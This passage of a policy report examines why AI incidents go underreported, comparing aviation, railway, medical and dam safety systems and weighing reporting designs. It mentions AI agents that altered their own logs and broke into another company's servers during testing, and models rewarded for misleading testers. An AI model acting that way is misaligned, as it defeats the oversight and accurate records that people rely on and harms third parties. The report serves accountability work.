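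A wider duty would also cover failures that have little to do with a model's ability. The transcription software that invented a drug habit for an Australian patient, for example, posed a risk because a clinic trusted it. But a duty on every business that uses an agent would be expensive, and many of these businesses could not investigate a failure or even detect one. The EU's approach to high-risk systems is a possible compromise, since it requires the user to notify the maker, who is better placed to find the cause. It works less well when a business has modified an open-weight model, because the original developer may have no record of the changes and no customer relationship with the business.

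Matias and Zhang also warn that investigators may be unable to rely on what a model reveals about itself. Training by trial and error can reward a model for misleading its testers, and they say science has no reliable method for minimising this problem. If a model altered its own logs, as agents at OpenAI did, its developer could submit an honest incident report based on the changed records.

The two researchers think the RAISE Act gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting. They call for easier ways to report, common standards for incident reports and the analyses that follow, and strong rules on conflicts of interest. Easier reporting matters more as the duty to report widens. OpenAI can assign a team to write a 37-page technical report, but a small clinic would need a form that a receptionist could finish in a few minutes.

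## Which explanations for low participation fit the cases

Lawsuits, trade secrets and vague rules are the usual explanations for why AI companies report so few incidents. Dam owners, pilots, railways and hospitals face some of the same obstacles, so comparing the eight cases gives a rough test of each explanation.

| Case | Who reports | What they gain | Who receives the reports | Protection | Best coverage estimate |
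|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dams | State officials, mostly about dams they do not own | Shared lessons; a weak link to federal grants | The state officials' association | None specific | Unknown |
| Aviation | Pilots, crews, controllers and mechanics; airport staff for wildlife strikes | A waiver of FAA penalties; identification of struck birds | NASA; the FAA for wildlife strikes | Confidentiality and a ban on using NASA reports to punish | Unknown for NASA's system; 91% for wildlife strikes on commercial aircraft at certificated airports |
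| Railways | Workers at member railways | No discipline for a qualifying event | NASA, then a review team at the railway | Confidentiality; employer and regulator waive penalties | Unknown; members' agreements covered 23% of eligible workers in 2022 |
| Medicine | Manufacturers by law; clinicians, patients and hospitals mostly by choice | Manufacturers avoid penalties; hospitals get advice | The FDA; patient safety organisations | Legal privilege for hospitals' analysis | 1% to 15% of hospital harm, through staff reports; 6% of drug reactions |
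| AI collections built from news | Editors and volunteers | Nothing | Non-profits and the OECD | None | Unknown |
| Self-driving cars | Companies that NHTSA names | They avoid fines | NHTSA | Secrecy for parts of each report | Unknown |
| Voluntary AI exchanges | Member companies and other contributors | Access to others' reports | MITRE, fellow members or an industry body | Confidentiality but no immunity | Unknown |
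| Legal duties on AI developers | Mainly frontier developers | They avoid fines | The EU's AI Office and state agencies | Confidentiality in California; in the EU, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing | Unknown |

Nobody appears to have estimated what share of incidents gets reported in six of the eight cases, and aviation has an estimate only for wildlife strikes. NASA says its pilot reports cannot be used to measure how often events happen or to establish a stable trend, as *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes. Low participation in AI is therefore partly an inference, though a reasonable one, since companies have responded to only about 5% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database. But there is no evidence that AI companies report a smaller share of their failures than hospitals do.

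The hospital range comes from four sources. In two American studies, staff reports captured 1% and 14% of harm. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a 2016 review, which found that voluntary reports identify about 4% as many harmful events as a search of patients' records for warning signs. *Incident reporting systems* describes work by Blais and colleagues, who found that staff reports captured 15% of harm in one Canadian province.

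Legal protection alone does not predict what share of incidents people report. People report most wildlife strikes even though they have almost no legal protection for doing so. Hospitals have strong legal privilege, but their staff report little of the harm that occurs there. However, wildlife strikes are unusually easy to report.

### Lawsuits, regulators and trade secrets

Fear of lawsuits fits the voluntary exchanges best. SAFE would ask a company to describe how its agent broke into someone else's servers, but would not limit the victim's right to sue. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined the alliance behind SAFE by August 2026. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, also attributes companies' silence mainly to liability.

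Liability can't be the whole explanation for low participation in AI incident reporting. Flood victims can sue a dam owner and patients can sue a hospital, yet both industries still produce incident records. State officials report failures at dams they don't own, and 59% of general hospitals work with a patient safety organisation.

Removing the legal risk may also increase reporting less than people expect. Wei and Heim cite a 2005 survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if nobody could demand the reports in a lawsuit. Congress created such a protection that year, but in the October 2018 sample of patients, hospitals' systems still missed about half of the harm, most often because staff did not consider it harm.

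Company filings cover risks that could lead to lawsuits more often than risks that rarely do, which is almost the opposite of what fear of lawsuits would predict. Allmendinger and colleagues found that filings covered the relevant type of risk for fewer than half of incidents involving discrimination or privacy, whose victims can seek compensation. The filings covered it for almost no incidents involving disinformation or harm to the news media, which rarely give any one person a claim. Companies can be liable for misleading filings, so leaving out a risk can also expose them to legal penalties. However, the filings mostly warn about types of risk, which is much safer for a company than describing its own failure.

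Liability may do more to make reports vague than to prevent them, so a regulator could receive every report on time and still learn little. Wei and Heim cite research showing that firms worried about lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records. Cruise reported its San Francisco crash promptly but left out that its taxi had dragged the pedestrian, although nobody has shown that fear of a lawsuit was the reason.

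Aviation provides the classic evidence that people will not admit mistakes to a body that can punish them. For this reason, the FAA handed its reporting programme to NASA within months. Some pilots still hold back, and *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites interviews in which pilots working in Greece described fear of blame, stigma and damage to their careers.

However, fear of the regulator does not stop compulsory reporting. Carmakers send NHTSA thousands of crash reports a year, even though NHTSA can fine them and order recalls. Nor does a neutral recipient guarantee reports. NASA also processes reports from railways, but most railways have not joined its reporting program. Neutrality probably matters most when people can choose whether to admit their own mistakes.

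Regulators can also be reluctant to collect reports. Wei and Heim note that an agency may avoid asking for reports if a long list of failures would make it look bad. State dam officials face a mild version of this problem, because a failure can raise questions about their inspections.

The self-driving car reports provide the clearest support for commercial secrecy as an explanation, because Tesla has often withheld its written accounts from the public. AI developers have also been reluctant to share facts about their models and training data, according to Wei and Heim. Another company might need those facts to avoid repeating a failure.

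Tesla still has to file the reports, so secrecy limits what other companies can learn from them more than what NHTSA receives. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* makes the related point that outsiders cannot analyse reports that developers keep in-house. The railway case is evidence against secrecy as a general explanation, because most freight railways do not take part even though a worker's account of driving through a misaligned switch gives away no valuable design.

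### Unclear definitions and undetected incidents

The best evidence that unclear definitions reduce reporting comes from hospitals, where administrators said that staff had not considered most of the harm reportable. Vague rules also help companies withhold information about problems they know about. Wei and Heim cite a 2005 study of NHTSA investigations in which the rules did not make clear which documents about defects carmakers had to hand over. Manufacturers denied that defects existed and sent confusing answers, and one later recalled vehicles for the problems NHTSA had identified.

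The public AI collections disagree about what an incident is, and one difference matters particularly for participation. The AIAAIC repository's definition, as Agarwal and Nene quote it, covers an event that "becomes public", so it excludes failures that companies keep secret. *The Agent Incident Registry* partly addresses the problem of changing definitions. It gives each incident a permanent identifier and stores the classification separately, so editors can reclassify old cases without losing track of them.

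California's law counts against the idea that clearer definitions would be enough, because a company can follow a precise rule and still not report the events that matter most. The law's threshold for catastrophic harm is fairly definite, but the Hugging Face breach fell below it. The exemption for encrypted data in data-breach laws had a similar flaw. Wei and Heim report that consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that stopped the exemption from covering thefts of the encryption key.

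Some incidents go unreported because the company does not know about them. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false murder tip, and OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face breach only after the victim announced it. This is a much weaker explanation for railways. A train driver who has been speeding usually knows it, and many workers whose employers never joined C3RS also know of incidents.

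These obstacles compound, so a remedy that fully removes one of them can still leave most incidents unreported. Suppose 1,000 incidents occur at AI companies in a year. Engineers detect half of them, staff recognise half of those as reportable, and companies report half of what staff recognise. The authorities receive 125 reports. If a safe harbour persuaded companies to report everything their staff recognised, the total would rise to 250, and 750 incidents would still be missing. Perfect detection alone would also raise the total to 250.

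### Unions and scattered harms

Aviation supports the idea that reporting needs an organised workforce. Unions help run many airlines' safety action programmes and can defend a member whose employer breaks its promise not to punish people who report. AI companies have almost no unions. Dam reporting also supports the idea, though more weakly. The officials who send in records belong to a professional association and know the people who use those records.

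Railways and medicine both count against this explanation. Rail unions urged the large freight companies to join C3RS, but workers cannot use it until their company agrees to join. Doctors have powerful professional bodies, but nurses file most hospital reports. Unions can protect workers who want to report, but they can't enrol an employer or persuade a doctor that a bad reaction counts as harm.

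The last explanation is that AI causes harm in so many industries that no single group of people or regulator sees most of it. This explanation fits the news-based collections well. Of the 3,828 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues classed as malicious use, 1,706 (45%) had no named provider or deployer. A regulator that doesn't know which system a scammer used cannot ask the system's maker for a report.

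Organisations that only use AI may also pay less attention to its risks than those that make it. In the same study, companies had warned investors about the relevant type of risk before 58% of the incidents in which they provided the system, but before 24% of those in which they only deployed it. Deployers may have relied on general warnings about faulty products, which the researchers did not count.

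The pesticide case shows that authorities can collect reports of widely scattered harm. Pesticides can poison the workers who spray them and people who later eat the crops. Wei and Heim describe a reporting network that includes farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, hospitals and most American states. Local bodies pass information to state bodies, which pass it to national ones. Nearly everyone who might notice a poisoning has a way to report it, though the network may not catch most poisonings.

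Freight railways are a single industry with one main safety regulator and a handful of dominant companies, yet participation is still low. Scattered harm makes AI incidents harder to collect, but a more concentrated industry wouldn't by itself make companies report.

### Estimating coverage from two lists

Researchers could test these explanations much better if they knew what share of AI incidents each system records. Epidemiologists use capture–recapture, a method from ecology, to estimate how many cases of a disease went unrecorded. They base the estimate on the overlap between two incomplete lists of cases.

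Suppose one list contains 600 AI incidents from a single year, another contains 500, and 200 incidents are on both. The second list has captured 200 of the 600 incidents on the first list, or a third. If it captured a third of all incidents, its 500 entries are a third of the total, so the total is 1,500. As a formula:

total = (first list × second list) / overlap = (600 × 500) / 200 = 1,500

The lists contain 600 + 500 − 200 = 900 different incidents. Together, they cover 60% of the 1,500 incidents, and 600 are on neither list.

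*Hepatitis A surveillance* uses a slightly different formula that reduces a bias in small samples. With the same numbers, the formula gives 1,497, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1,367 to 1,627. The interval accounts only for chance, so the real error could be much larger if the lists do not meet the method's assumptions.

*Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* sets out four of these assumptions:

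- Both lists cover the same clearly defined population.
- Researchers can reliably tell when two records describe the same case.
- The lists are independent of each other.
- Every case has the same chance of entering each list.

The third assumption is far from true of the public AI collections. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) analyses 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD monitor, and every entry comes from news reports.

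When lists draw on the same sources, they overlap more and the estimated total is too small. Suppose again that 1,500 incidents occurred and that the lists contain 600 and 500, but that the editors read the same newspapers, so the lists share 300 entries instead of 200. The formula now gives (600 × 500) / 300 = 1,000. The lists contain 800 different incidents, so coverage appears to be 80%. It is really 53%, down from 60% when the lists shared 200 entries.

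*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, because researchers need a third list to check whether the first two depend on each other. A third list built from the same news coverage as the first two would not solve this problem.

The fourth assumption also fails, because a death is more likely than a near miss to enter any list. This too inflates the overlap. Researchers could reduce the error by estimating deaths and near misses separately. News coverage can also change over time. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites research showing that news attention per fatal air accident rose between 1996 and 2017, even as such accidents became less frequent.

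Matching errors usually push the estimate the other way. If researchers failed to recognise 50 of the 200 shared incidents, the estimate would rise from 1,500 to 2,000. *The use of capture-recapture methods to provide better estimates*, on norovirus outbreaks from seafood in England, matched records by the name and location of the restaurant or other establishment and by dates no more than two weeks apart. AI incidents often lack such clear markers. The OECD monitor sometimes combines several events in one entry, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, so researchers may not be able to tell which event the entry matches.

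A list built from news reports works better alongside official records. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* compared official death records for 2015 with The Counted, a list of people killed by American police that drew on news reports. Among deaths matched between the two sources, the official records attributed only about 45% to police action.

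California officials could similarly match the confidential reports they receive against the AI Incident Database and publish only the totals. Outsiders would struggle to do this, because the state's anonymised summaries probably won't contain enough detail to match events.

Those two lists would not be fully independent either. A company might report an incident because a journalist had already called about it, which would make the estimated total too low. Or it might handle an incident confidentially and so keep it out of the news, which would make the estimate too high. Officials might also have too few reports to compare.

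### Two designs for AI

Two proposals for the United States combine compulsory and voluntary reporting but differ on whom to protect and who should receive the information. Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase, writing for CSET in March 2024, proposed one of them. Frase also sat on the board of the non-profit that oversees the AI Incident Database. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, proposes a system modelled on adverse event reporting in medicine.

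| | Dixon and Frase | Gailmard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reports | "Covered" incidents, which later research would define | At first, only severe events, from the main AI developers |
| Voluntary reports | Incidents outside the legal duty | Less severe harm, and reports from users and businesses |
| Reports from the public | A separate channel | Part of the voluntary channel |
| Who receives reports | Independent bodies that follow one federal standard | Mostly existing agencies, with central coordination |
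| Protection for reporters | No safe harbour proposed | A safe harbour, except for wilful negligence or misconduct |
| Investigation | A new independent agency | Existing agencies, with help from universities |

Dixon and Frase argue that voluntary reporting misses too much. Their most striking evidence comes from New York, where hospitals reported 11,028 adverse events to a compulsory state system between 1998 and 2003. Over a similar period, a national voluntary system received 176 reports from the state. The comparison exaggerates the effect of making reporting compulsory, because the voluntary system asked only for events that caused death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm.

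Some of their other comparisons are weaker. They compare 42 crashes that NHTSA investigated between 2016 and 2021 with 522 that it recorded in the two years after it made reporting compulsory. But an agency investigates only some of the crashes it hears about, and more cars had the technology in the later period. They also write that only 103 providers, out of 6,129 hospitals, had registered for the federal patient safety programme. The 103 are probably the organisations that collect reports, not hospitals, since more than half of general hospitals work with one of these organisations.

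Even so, a legal duty would remove one obstacle, because companies covered by the law could not decline to join as most freight railways did. The public channel would let victims report a company that stayed silent. Dixon and Frase also want AI systems to record technical data automatically, as aircraft do, which would help companies detect incidents and give investigators better evidence than a company's own summary.

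Their design does little about fear of lawsuits, because none of its recommendations limits how plaintiffs can use a report. It also leaves someone else to define a covered incident, which is the hardest term to define. An investigation agency would also need enough staff to finish its work. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites a paper showing that only 57% of 269 commercial air accidents from 2018 to 2023 had a published final report, partly because some states lacked the capacity.

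Gailmard and colleagues address liability by proposing that companies that report promptly and openly escape punitive enforcement. These companies could also receive combined industry data or technical help, giving them a private benefit from reporting that the public AI collections do not offer. The duty to report would begin with safety-critical failures, malicious behaviour by a model and security breaches. Regulators would regularly review the list of reportable incidents, so they could start with a manageable number of reports and add more types later.

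NASA's aviation reporting system is a weaker precedent for the safe harbour than they suggest. They list it as shielding reporters from civil liability and FAA enforcement, but the FAA's waiver is narrower and excludes accidents. An AI safe harbour for severe events would therefore go well beyond what pilots get, and would disadvantage people harmed by AI systems.

Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that their system would not solve the problem of detection, since people can report only what they notice and recognise. They mention a federal cybersecurity programme that told more than 7,600 organisations about weaknesses in their systems, which led to repairs of more than 3 million flaws. An AI regulator could actively monitor for unsafe agents in a similar way, but their proposal relies on people to send in reports. They also concede that a count of reports means little without figures on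 how much people use each model, and that a narrow reporting duty would leave out existing problems such as bias.

The two teams disagree most clearly about whether existing regulators should collect AI incident reports. Gailmard and colleagues would send reports about AI in medical devices to the FDA and reports about AI in aviation to NASA's system. This would be cheaper than building a new system and would spare companies some duplicate forms. Dixon and Frase criticised a similar plan from a federal advisory committee because some incidents involving general-purpose AI could be left without a responsible agency. A chatbot that encourages suicide, for example, may not count as a medical device. Existing forms can also be poorly suited to AI incidents, as the missing information in the FDA's reports on AI devices shows.

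Both designs would have trouble with the incidents of 2026. Gailmard and colleagues include security breaches among the first events that companies would have to report, but they designed their system for AI already in use. OpenAI's agents were in an internal test when they broke into Hugging Face, so lawmakers would have to extend the duty to testing, as GovAI recommends. Dixon and Frase define an incident by the harm an AI system causes, whether or not the company has released the system, so the breach could qualify.

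The false murder tip probably would not meet their definition, which requires actual harm, because the police website treated the tip as spam. Gailmard and colleagues accept near misses, so under their system Anthropic could have reported the tip voluntarily, but only after finding it in its logs.
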